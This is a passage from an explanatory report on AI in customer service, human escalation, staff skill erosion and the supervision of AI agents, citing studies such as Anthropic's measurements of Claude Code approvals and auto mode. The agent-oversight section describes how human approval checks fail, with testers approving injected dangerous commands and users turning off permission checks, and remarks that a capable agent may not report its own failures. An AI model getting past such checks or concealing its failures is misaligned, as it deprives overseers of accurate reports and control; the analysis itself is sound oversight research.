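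Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, reports that the AI agent and staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores. Benioff said the AI's total covered nine months, according to HR Dive. If the staff total covers the same period, 5,000 people had about 300 conversations each, or fewer than eight a week. Either many of these cases take hours or many of the 5,000 do other work. The similar scores don't show that the AI could do the employees' jobs, because staff received the cases it couldn't resolve.

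Commonwealth Bank had to defend its figures before a tribunal after employees disputed them. Salesforce has faced no comparable public test, though a former employee called Benioff's account a lie. Mitchell notes that ServiceNow, a competitor, kept its support headcount steady while its AI agents deflected 75% of queries.

Large cuts may not be typical. *AI가 고객센터 상담원 일자리 뺏을 줄 알았는데* (백, 2026) describes a survey by the Korean business platform Remember of customer-service employees and managers in four industries whose companies had adopted AI. Staff numbers had fallen at 18% of the companies and risen at 29%, while 45% had reassigned people without cutting jobs. Some of the companies that hired may have done so because they were growing. Customers had most often reacted by asking for a person (50%) or raising the same problem again (45%), both of which create work for staff.

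### Calls that the software creates

Automation was creating work for staff before language models arrived. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, studied a large telecoms company that replaced its phone menu with a system callers could talk to. Calls became longer, but complaints fell. The 2020 working paper found no significant overall increase in demand for human staff, while the 2023 journal version found a temporary one. When the system misheard callers, more of them asked for a person and more complained. Some of those callers may have had complicated problems they would have taken to a person anyway.

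Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but staff in South Korea describe newer ways that software adds to their work. At one bank, the AI messages customers about matters such as closing dormant accounts, which prompts more calls. It does this even on Mondays, when the lines are busiest. A car insurer's bot phones customers about three times after an accident to check the details. According to Bizhankook's *Rising Complaints, Falling Jobs*, those who miss the calls often ring the main number, and an employee has to explain why the bot called.

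Some callers report a lost card because that option reaches a person quickly, then raise their real problem. One employee told The Korea Times that reports of lost cards had risen sharply since her company introduced AI. A manager who relied on those reports could misjudge what customers need.

Since November 2026, some callers have been AI systems. A bank employee interviewed in The Korea Times' *When AI fails* (2026) at first got about one call a week from a customer's AI assistant, and two weeks later she was getting two or three a day. Some requests require the bank to confirm the customer's identity, and the assistants offer to do this themselves. When she explains why they can't, they ask her to phone the customer, and she sometimes does while other calls pile up.

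Even a little extra work reduces the savings in the invented call centre. Suppose one in ten of the 600 customers comes back and takes 10 minutes of an employee's time, and a quarter of all calls to staff begin with two minutes of complaints about the software. The quarter comes from a card company employee's estimate of her own calls, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Contacts for staff | Minutes of work | Work saved |
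|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 1,000 | 6,400 | none |
| Software takes 600 easy contacts | 400 | 4,000 | 37.5% |
| 60 of those customers come back | 460 | 4,600 | 28% |
| A quarter of calls also begin with complaints | 460 | 4,830 | 25% |

The centre would then need about 12 people instead of 10. A report on contacts alone would still show a drop of 54%.

### What workers report

The research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 call-centre workers between September and November 2025. *Study finds AI introduction has worsened conditions* (Lee, 2026) reports that 63.1% had dealt with complaints about AI systems and 60.8% said their working conditions had worsened. Only 1.5% said their employer had consulted workers about the AI.

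In the survey, average daily complaints rose 18%, from 8.55 before AI to 10.08 afterwards. Workers were also taking fewer calls a day, so complaints per call must have risen by more than 18%. The bank employee who now talks to AI assistants estimates that customers show irritation about three times as often as before. Her estimate is for one job, while the survey covers workers across the country, including some at call centres without AI.

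A union has an interest in such results, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer. The reported change in complaints also depends on how well workers remembered the time before AI. But fewer and longer calls would be expected if automation took the easy cases, and that finding is harder to explain by resentment alone.

Sean O'Brady, who studies call-centre work at McMaster University in Canada, describes a similar change in an interview for *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026). He says most of the work now consists of complicated calls that make customers angry. He also says many workers are on medication and more are taking stress leave, but gives no figures. Automation is only one possible cause, because call centres were already stressful and employers have also increased monitoring.

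O'Brady warns that managers can now search AI-made transcripts for every mistake an employee makes and use them to justify a dismissal. Such counts are misleading when the mix of easy and hard cases changes. In the invented call centre, an employee who makes a mistake in 2% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones would have an overall error rate of 4.4% with the old mix and 8% with the new one, despite being just as good at the job.

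Automated monitoring makes mistakes too. In one Korean case, an AI system that scored employees' calls deducted points because it mistook the number 18 for a swear word.

Unions have won some protection through collective bargaining. O'Brady cites agreements that restrict managers' use of performance data to discipline workers, and one that bans tracking calls by keyword search. Some agreements give employees who would lose their jobs a right to another position in the company. In cases his team examined in Germany and Italy, employers could monitor teams but not individuals. He says surveys show better service where workers can use their experience without fear of punishment, though that may be partly because better-run companies allow more freedom.

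Vendors report the same trend as workers, but in more positive terms. Cresta, which sells AI for call centres, surveyed 300 customer-service leaders for *The Hybrid CX Organization* (2026), and 93% said the calls handled by people were becoming more complex. The leaders also reported that AI handled only 9% of conversations alone. In the invented call centre, automating 9% of contacts, all of them easy, would lengthen the average contact by only about 4%, from 6.4 to 6.6 minutes. So either something else is also making calls harder, such as customers solving easy problems elsewhere, or some leaders were reporting what they expected to happen.

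### When harder work suits people

A harder mix of cases doesn't necessarily make people worse at their jobs. Nan Jia, Xueming Luo and two colleagues tested this at a telemarketing company that sold credit cards. They published the experiment in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 2024, and Translational Research Center's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025) summarises it.

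The researchers randomly assigned 3,144 potential customers to all-human teams or to teams in which a chatbot approached the customer first. The chatbot followed a script to find out who was interested, then passed those people to a human seller. The forty sellers were divided into a more skilled and a less skilled group. The researchers measured creativity by the share of questions outside the chatbot's training that a seller answered successfully.

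Sellers who worked with the chatbot answered 2.33 times as many of these questions, and credit card sales nearly doubled. The more skilled sellers gained most. The 28 employees interviewed said the work had become harder but also more satisfying. Before, they had spent most of their time on unanswered calls and people who hung up. With the chatbot, almost every call was a real conversation, which gave them more chances to try new ways of answering questions.

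The less skilled sellers met the same demanding customers and often couldn't persuade them. Luo, Jia and colleagues report in *From Mundane to Creative* that these sellers felt nervous and demoralised, and that many didn't want the company to extend its use of AI. They asked for more training and for chances to learn from skilled colleagues.

The experiment is good evidence that removing routine work can help skilled staff, but its customers were very different from those who reach a call centre after a bot has failed. The chatbot screened out people who didn't want a credit card, so sellers spoke to those who were interested. A customer-service bot leaves staff with the people it couldn't satisfy, some of whom are angry before the call begins. At Taobao, staff also did slightly better on their other chats when an AI agent took some of their work, but the agent took only a small share.

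Automation also leaves less work that beginners can do while they learn to become skilled staff. In the invented call centre, easy contacts provided enough work for seven of the 16 employees before automation. Afterwards, the 100 easy contacts that remain provide enough work for one of the ten employees.

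## How staff lose or keep the skill to handle escalated cases

Most people who are good at hard cases first handled thousands of ordinary ones. Automation can wear away that skill in three ways.

When software takes the simple claims, experienced staff lose skills they no longer practice, which is called *skill erosion*. An adjuster who used to settle burglary claims every day may, after two years of handling only disputes, have to look up rules she once knew by heart. New staff haven't learned these skills yet and have no simple claims to start on, so a beginner's first burglary claim may be one that a colleague with ten years' experience would find difficult.

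Both groups also lose their sense of what a normal case looks like. Suppose an adjuster used to see 100 theft claims a month, two of them fraudulent, and now sees ten, including the same two. She is right to be more suspicious of each claim, but she no longer sees the 90 ordinary ones that would show her how often honest people lose a receipt or get a date wrong. She therefore has less to go on in deciding which of the ten are fraudulent.

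*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that losing a skill is the most visible of the harms it discusses, because earlier assessments show what the person could once do. A beginner who never learned the skill has no earlier assessment for comparison. Skill loss is also, in principle, the simplest of these harms to fix, by having the person practice again.

### Bainbridge's ironies

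Concern about this problem goes back at least to the 1980s. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and people stepped in when something went wrong. By an irony she meant a result that is the direct opposite of what people expect. She argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate.

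Operators of an automated plant have to take over in an emergency, when the job demands more skill than usual. An experienced operator who needs to change a setting makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the plant moves smoothly to its new level. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. These skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching a screen may in effect be inexperienced again when an emergency comes.

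Knowledge also fades when people don't use it. They quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

She also described a kind of knowledge that lasts only for a shift. Manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that feel and must decide with very little information. In customer service, similarly, when a software bug logs thousands of people out, employees who have been answering ordinary questions all morning will probably notice the jump in messages, while those who receive only escalations may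 not hear of it until hours later.

Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who had little to do between failures, escalation staff handle hard cases all day and so keep practising the most difficult part of their work. They are more likely to lose their fluency with routine cases and their sense of what is normal. Bainbridge's argument applies more directly to people who supervise a system that rarely fails, or to bank staff who must answer every call themselves when the software breaks down. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

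### Missing measurements

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of skill erosion in a call centre or claims office. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, but the survey recorded leaders' impressions and did not test staff. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* warns that people who only supervise AI may lose skills over time, but the Taobao experiment included nobody in that role.

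The figures companies already collect can't settle whether staff lose or keep their skill. In the invented call centre, the employee's error rate rose from 4.4% to 8% only because her cases got harder. If she had also lost some skill and got 12% of hard cases wrong instead of 10%, her overall rate would have been 9.5%. Her manager would have seen an increase of 5.1 points but couldn't have told that lost skill accounted for only 1.5 of them.

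*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a more general gap in the evidence. Large-scale records of everyday AI use show people applying skills they already have, but not whether anyone is learning. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only in small groups.

A direct test would be easy to design. Before automating, a company could have its staff handle a set of old cases without AI. A year later, it could give them similar cases and compare the change in their performance with that of colleagues whose work had stayed the same. For beginners, it could compare each year's recruits with earlier recruits after the same number of months in the job.

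### Support staff during AI outages

The closest evidence from customer service suggests that staff learn from working with AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents working for a large business software company. In stages, the company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

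Agents using the AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth showed no significant gain, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. New agents resolved about 1.8 problems per hour at first. Those who had the AI from the start reached 2.5 in two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

People who work faster with an AI assistant may be learning from it or just relying on it. To find out which, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at what happened during the assistant's outages, which lasted from minutes to hours. Chats during outages were 15–25% shorter than before agents had the AI. Agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster without it, but those who had used it for three months were, as one would expect if they were learning. Agents who had followed its suggestions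 closely improved, while those who had mostly ignored them did not.

This evidence is thin because outages were rare and the researchers knew how long each chat lasted but not whether the agent had solved the problem. Chats were only 10–15% shorter than before when the AI was working, so taken literally, the estimates mean that agents got faster when it broke. More likely, the estimates are noisy or the outages coincided with easier chats. The result is evidence against a large, rapid loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a slow one among experienced staff.

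*Generative AI in Action* describes a four-week experiment in which Alibaba tested a similar assistant on 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job. Access to the tool raised the ratings of the weakest fifth by 0.81 points out of 5 and lowered those of the strongest fifth by 0.28. The strongest agents' customers also contacted support again slightly more often. These agents spent more time in other customers' chats and took longer to reply, so the researchers suspect that the tool disrupted how they worked. That sounds more like distraction than lost skill, and four weeks is a short time in which to lose skill. The day after the experiment ended, Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents, which left no comparison group that might have shown a slower decline.

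### Doctors and programmers

The most worrying result comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect growths. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the study covered only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648).

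Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since its plausible range is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study wasn't randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and once the AI was available, doctors may have chosen different kinds of patients for examinations without it. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and searched less carefully when it was off, which would harm patients just as much but might be easier to reverse.

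In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks in Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

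The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. Among those with the assistant, scores varied greatly depending on how they used it.

| What they asked the AI to do | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
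| Repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. The difference between the two randomised groups is firmer evidence, and Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, had no reason to exaggerate it.

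### Why advice may teach and removal may not

The support agents who followed the AI most closely seem to have learned the most from it, while the programmers who let it write everything learned little. The most likely reason is that a support agent has to read the customer's problem before choosing a suggested reply and then sees how the customer responds, whereas a programmer can paste in working code without reading it. The support study also measured speed, which an agent can improve by picking up a few good phrases, while the programmers' quiz tested understanding.

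Employees can't learn from cases that software handles without them. If a bot pays a simple refund by itself, the employee never sees the request, the answer or the customer's reaction. Bainbridge thought that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and the employee gets neither from these cases. The good results for beginners with an AI assistant therefore don't show that beginners will learn when the AI works alone.

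Advice from an AI doesn't guarantee learning either. The Polish doctors still carried out every colonoscopy themselves, but the AI took over part of the search for growths, and if the result is real, they got worse at that part. An assistant that diagnosed every customer's problem might similarly weaken an employee's ability to diagnose problems without affecting their ability to calm an angry caller.

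### How much work a person has to keep

Singh and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem for any job in which AI does most of the work and a person steps in when it fails. It uses four quantities:

- *s*, the person's skill, measured as the share of a standard workload they complete correctly without help
- α, the AI's capability when it works, measured the same way
- π, the chance that the AI fails and the person has to do the task alone
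- *h*, the share of the workflow that still passes through the person

For someone less skilled than the AI, skill in the next period is

s + (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

where φ is the rate of learning and γ the rate of erosion. If the part in square brackets is positive, the person's skill moves towards the AI's level. If it is negative, the skill moves away. It is zero when

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

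so this is the share of the work a person must keep for their skill to hold steady.

Suppose an employee's skill is 0.6, the AI's capability is 0.9, the AI fails 20% of the time, and half the work still passes through the employee. With φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, the values Singh and colleagues use in their numerical examples, the bracket is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3) − 0.3, or −0.1. Multiplying by 0.8 and by the 0.3 gap between the AI's capability and the employee's skill gives −0.024, so the employee's skill falls from 0.600 to 0.576.

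| Share of the work that passes through the person | Skill in the next period |
|---|---|
| None | 0.528 |
| 50% | 0.576 |
| 75% | 0.600 |
| All | 0.624 |

The employee loses skill faster than they regain it. After one period with no involvement, they would need three periods of full involvement to get back above 0.6. The break-even share also rises as the AI improves, because rarer failures give less practice. It is 75% in this example, 86% if the AI fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. With these values, a company could preserve its employees' skill only by routing nearly everything through them, which would defeat the purpose of automating. But the learning and erosion rates are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for service staff, so the direction of the result is more informative than the percentages.

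The model also assumes that people who are at least as good as the AI lose no skill, however little of the work they do. Companies escalate cases mainly to people who are better than the software at that kind of case, so the model leaves out the loss of skill that would hurt companies most.

### When a company has a reason to pay for practice

Involving a person who is less accurate than the AI lowers output today. In the example above, if the employee steps in only when the AI fails, the two complete 84 of every 100 tasks correctly. Suppose full involvement would pull the AI's results halfway down to the employee's level. Keeping the employee involved at the break-even share of 75% would then reduce the total from 84 to 75. In the next period, the preserved skill adds only about 1.4 correct tasks per 100, because the company needs it only when the AI fails.

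Giving up nine tasks now to gain 1.4 later isn't worthwhile. If involvement interfered with the AI's work only a tenth as much, the company would lose 0.9 tasks, and the practice could be worthwhile, depending on how much more the company had to pay a skilled employee. The calculation is also based on all tasks being equally valuable, and it stops after one period. A company whose AI tends to fail on its most expensive cases would have a stronger reason to give employees this practice.

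The more reliable a company expects its AI to become, the less reason it has to give practice to employees who can't move to a competitor, because it will need their skill less often. It gives the most practice to the least skilled of these employees, because they cost the least to bring up to a usable level.

Singh and colleagues then add a second employer that pays the same wages. Workers now prefer the job that will teach them more, so employers use practice to attract staff and direct it towards more skilled workers. In this version, the incentive to provide practice can be highest when the AI is moderately reliable. The model assumes that people learn both from watching the AI work and from doing the job when it fails, so the amount they learn depends on the AI's success rate multiplied by its failure rate. That product is about 0.01 when the AI fails 1% of the time and 0.25 when it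 fails half the time. As failures become more common, practice builds more skill and attracts more workers. Past some point, though, failures reduce the company's profit per worker so much that attracting more of them is hardly worth the cost.

In one of the paper's examples, the incentive to provide practice peaks when the AI fails about half the time. Few companies would let such a system handle refunds, although Taobao's agent handed 65% of its chats to people. Improving the AI's reliability from 90% to 99% in that example would reduce the incentive, as it does with a single employer.

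The peak also weakens or disappears if people learn only from the AI's successes or only from its failures. If workers don't care much about what a job teaches them, competition reduces practice instead, since a rival can hire the people a company has trained. The peak therefore seems more relevant to insurers that compete for good adjusters than to call centres whose staff are looking for any job with regular hours.

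### The loop between skill and threshold

Under the threshold formula, once it allows for human error, a company should let the software keep more cases when its staff make more mistakes. If staff also make more mistakes when they get fewer cases, a company that follows the formula will then send them even fewer, and their mistakes will increase again. This is a deduction from the formula, and there seems to be no documented case of it.

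In the earlier example, a person's time costs $8, a mistake costs $80 and staff get 5% of cases wrong. The best threshold is 85%, and with confidence spread evenly between 50% and 100%, staff receive 70% of cases. Suppose several experienced people leave and the staff error rate rises to 7%. Suppose also that it rises by another point for every four-point fall in the share of cases staff receive.

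| | Human error rate | Best threshold | Cases that go to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5% | 85% | 70% |
| After the departures | 7% | 83% | 66% |
| After the first loss of practice | 8% | 82% | 64% |
| After the second | 8.5% | 81.5% | 63% |
| Where it settles | 9% | 81% | 62% |

The loop doubles the original damage, from two points to four, and then stops. If the error rate instead rose by one point for every two-point fall in cases, the loop would continue until the software kept every case.

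How much skill staff lose depends on what makes people good at hard cases. The loop first removes the escalated cases in which the software's confidence is highest, leaving staff with the most doubtful ones. Staff lose little skill if practice on doubtful cases is enough to maintain it, but a lot if they also need regular practice on moderately difficult cases. Hiring and training can also break the loop.

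Each change of threshold is correct by the formula, but the formula includes only the cost of the case at hand and omits the value of the practice it gives staff. A company could add that value. If handling a case gives practice worth $2, the net cost of passing it to a person falls to $6, and the original threshold rises from 85% to 87.5%. Estimating the value of practice is hard because it requires knowing how quickly people lose skill.

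The software may also get worse. At the company Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the AI's developers trained it on the best agents' conversations. Those agents followed its suggestions more and more often, even though the quality of their work fell slightly. The researchers warn that with fewer original answers to learn from, later versions may be worse at solving new problems, though they found no such decline during the study. If it happened, the software would send more unfamiliar cases to people who had become less used to working out answers themselves.

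### Keeping staff in practice

The most direct remedy is to reserve some routine cases for people. In the invented call centre, software finishes 600 easy contacts a day and leaves enough work for ten employees. If it passed 60 of those contacts to staff, they would take 240 minutes, or about 0.6 of a full-time job, which is a tenth of the staff time the software saves. Each employee would handle about 15 easy contacts a day instead of ten. Alternatively, the centre could give beginners all 160 easy contacts, the 60 extra and the 100 that staff already handle, which would fill the days of one or two of them.

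The centre should choose the reserved contacts at random, so that staff see ordinary cases instead of ones the software flagged as unusual. It could also record what the software would have done with each contact and compare that with the employee's answer, which would provide a small daily audit at little extra cost. These customers may have to wait for something the software would have done at once. Reserving contacts only at quiet times would shorten the wait, though people who write then may not have typical problems.

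It is unclear how many cases staff must handle to keep their skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, while under the illustrative values in Singh and colleagues' model, people must keep at least three-quarters of the work. Neither is based on measurements of service staff. A company would have to start with a guess, test its employees on old cases every few months and adjust the number.

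Rotation gives people longer periods of ordinary work, but it needs more easy contacts than a company might expect. If each of the ten employees spent one week in four on easy contacts, the centre would need about 250 a day, and the software leaves only 100. Taking the other 150 back from the software would require one and a half full-time employees. Mixed roles like those at Taobao avoid this shortage because staff also handle cases of their own, but they help only if those cases use the skills the company wants to preserve.

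Staff can practise on simulated cases without taking live ones away from the software. An hour a week for each employee would use about 3% of the centre's working time. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but that training fast reactions required a realistic one. Service staff could work through old cases with known outcomes or practise with customers played by a language model, a method NatWest used to test its agent. Trainers can include rare events, such as a new type of scam, that an employee might otherwise first meet on a call with a frightened customer.

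Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because no simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. Simulated customers may also be too easy to deal with. In the staged conversations that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues examined, customers almost never demanded to speak to a person, so employees trained on similar conversations might be unprepared for callers who are already tired of talking to a machine.

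Companies can also have staff work without AI advice part of the time. Singh and colleagues list several ways to do this, including AI-free settings, a minimum number of unaided cases before newcomers get access, and a rule that people must commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. Committing to a judgement first adds about a minute per case, and staff can still use the AI to check their work.

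Beginners gain the most from AI, so customers lose the most when a company withholds it from them completely. At the software company, new agents with the assistant reached a level in two months that otherwise took eight or more, so a long unaided apprenticeship would mean slower service for many customers. The most skilled agents there and at Alibaba got little or no benefit from AI advice, so having them work unaided would barely affect customers and would keep them in practice. Beginners also need unaided practice, perhaps a few cases a day with a colleague checking their answers.

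Having staff approve the software's routine decisions takes less time than having them handle the cases, but it may not keep them familiar with ordinary cases, because they can approve refunds without paying attention. Bainbridge discussed a similar measure, in which operators had to write down a plant's readings so that they would pay attention, and observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staff would get more practice if they worked out the refund themselves before seeing the software's answer, but that takes nearly as long as handling the case.

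## What this implies for overseeing AI agents

A refund system handles a narrow range of requests, but other AI agents now have much broader jobs. A coding agent may edit dozens of files and run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and a purchasing agent may compare suppliers, place orders and pay invoices. Like a service desk, the company using them has to decide which actions the software takes alone and which go to a person.

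### How an agent's work differs from a service case

Suppose a purchasing agent restocking a warehouse misreads a catalogue and orders 400 boxes of gloves instead of 400 pairs. It then books a larger truck, rents extra storage and takes money from next month's budget to pay for it all, and each of these later steps is sensible given the order.

A customer whose refund never arrives will probably notice eventually, and can complain or ask for a person. When an AI agent orders too much stock for a warehouse, nobody is waiting for an answer. The supplier has no reason to object to a large order, so the warehouse staff may find out only when the truck arrives. A capable agent may not report its own failures either.

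The mistake is also harder to undo. Service cases are mostly separate, so a shop can correct one wrong refund without changing any others. The warehouse has to undo four connected decisions, and the supplier may not take the gloves back.

A retailer handles thousands of refund requests for broken headphones, so it can measure how often its software decides them correctly. A purchasing agent may negotiate a particular kind of contract only once, which would leave too few cases to measure. The software also changes quickly, and *Act or Escalate?* found differences between models, so an escalation rule tuned for one model may not suit its replacement.

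Agents are easier to oversee in some ways. The worst escalations at Taobao involved customers who had lost patience, whereas an agent can stop and wait without getting angry. A company can also log every command an agent runs, and can often test code before using it.

### How programmers supervise coding agents

Most of the evidence on supervision comes from programming, where people adopted agents early. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can let it take all actions without asking. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience in more than 40%.

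Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how many mistakes these users missed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

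Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to request approval for an action in 11%. Users most often interrupted to correct it or supply missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Anthropic warns that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

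Anthropic also sampled about a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. People therefore seem to check less of the complex work, where mistakes are harder to spot. Anthropic's model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

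### What approval catches

A person can oversee an agent without catching its mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after they had seen 50 or more requests.

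Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action before the agent takes it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since agents that pause less can do more work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests lead people to approve without reading. But he notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation.

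People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some rejections were surely matters of taste, but users who reject plans that often are probably reading them. A company would therefore do better to ask its staff to approve a few plans than hundreds of commands.

### Thresholds when steps build on each other

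The threshold formula still works for a single decision, but the cost of a mistake now includes redoing all the later work that depends on it. Suppose asking a person a question costs $8 of their time, and a wrong assumption goes unnoticed until the end of the task, when each step built on it costs $5 to redo.

| Steps that depend on the assumption | Cost if it is wrong | Ask a person if confidence is below |
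|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 | 20% |
| 10 | $50 | 84% |
| 40 | $200 | 96% |

An agent should therefore ask more readily at the start of a task than near the end. The case for early escalation is stronger for AI agents than for customer service, where the Taobao results suggest it but aren't a direct test.

Checking each step separately can also hide how the risk adds up. An agent that is 95% sure of every step never falls below a 90% threshold, but if errors are independent, the chance that it gets 20 such steps all right is 36%. A company could instead set the threshold for the whole task, but it would need to know how often the agent completes that kind of task correctly, which it won't know for new kinds of tasks.

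Rules based on the type of action don't need that history. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a framework for handing tasks between people and AI agents, with stricter limits on actions that nobody can undo, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the company. The system can give a failed step to another agent if the step is reversible, but should stop the work or call a person if it is irreversible and critical.

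Such a rule may need little staff time. Anthropic's study classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions an hour would take four irreversible ones, and a person who needed four minutes to review each would spend 16 minutes an hour on them. The share would be higher for an agent that mostly emails suppliers. The rule would also miss steps that are each reversible but hard to undo together, such as a month of bookkeeping under the wrong tax code.

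Some companies already set similar limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, contains interviews with engineers who let Claude Code work largely unattended. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, goes back to checking each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

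### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose a company's agents take 500 actions an hour and escalate 5% of them, and each review takes four minutes. That makes 25 reviews and 100 minutes of work an hour, so the company needs at least 1.7 reviewers before allowing for any queue.

In practice it needs more, because escalations don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and review times vary widely around the four-minute average, a standard queueing formula gives these waits:

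| Reviewers | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 minutes |
| 3 | 54 seconds |
| 4 | 11 seconds |

Two reviewers working without breaks can handle at most 30 cases an hour. If a new kind of task raises the escalation rate from 5% to 8%, 40 cases arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by ten an hour and reaches 80 by the end of an eight-hour day.

Four minutes may also be too short. An employee reviewing a refund reads one conversation, but someone reviewing an agent's sixtieth step may need to understand the 59 before it. At 12 minutes per review, the company needs at least five people.

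When agents have to wait, staff are tempted to loosen the rules because the delay holds up the company's own projects, whereas delays in customer service lead to complaints from customers. Anthropic's August article reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about system commands.

Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many mistakes, but they don't give a number. They compare this limit to the number of employees a manager can supervise. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary. That is one person's habit, and we can't tell from it what he misses.

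A company can estimate its own limit by giving reviewers different workloads and measuring how many known errors they catch. If they catch 80% at 15 reviews an hour and 50% at 30, the faster speed saves wages but lets more errors through.

### Why rarer failures make attention expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that paying people to supervise AI agents attentively can cost more as the agents improve, even though better agents make fewer mistakes. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises the argument, and Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

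The argument assumes that an employer can't see how carefully people check, only whether the final work is correct. Suppose checking an item takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 and always reveals any mistake. The company pays a bonus for each correct item. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus from 90% to 100%. That gain is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least $10. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $100, and the company pays it on every item, including the 99% that the AI got right.

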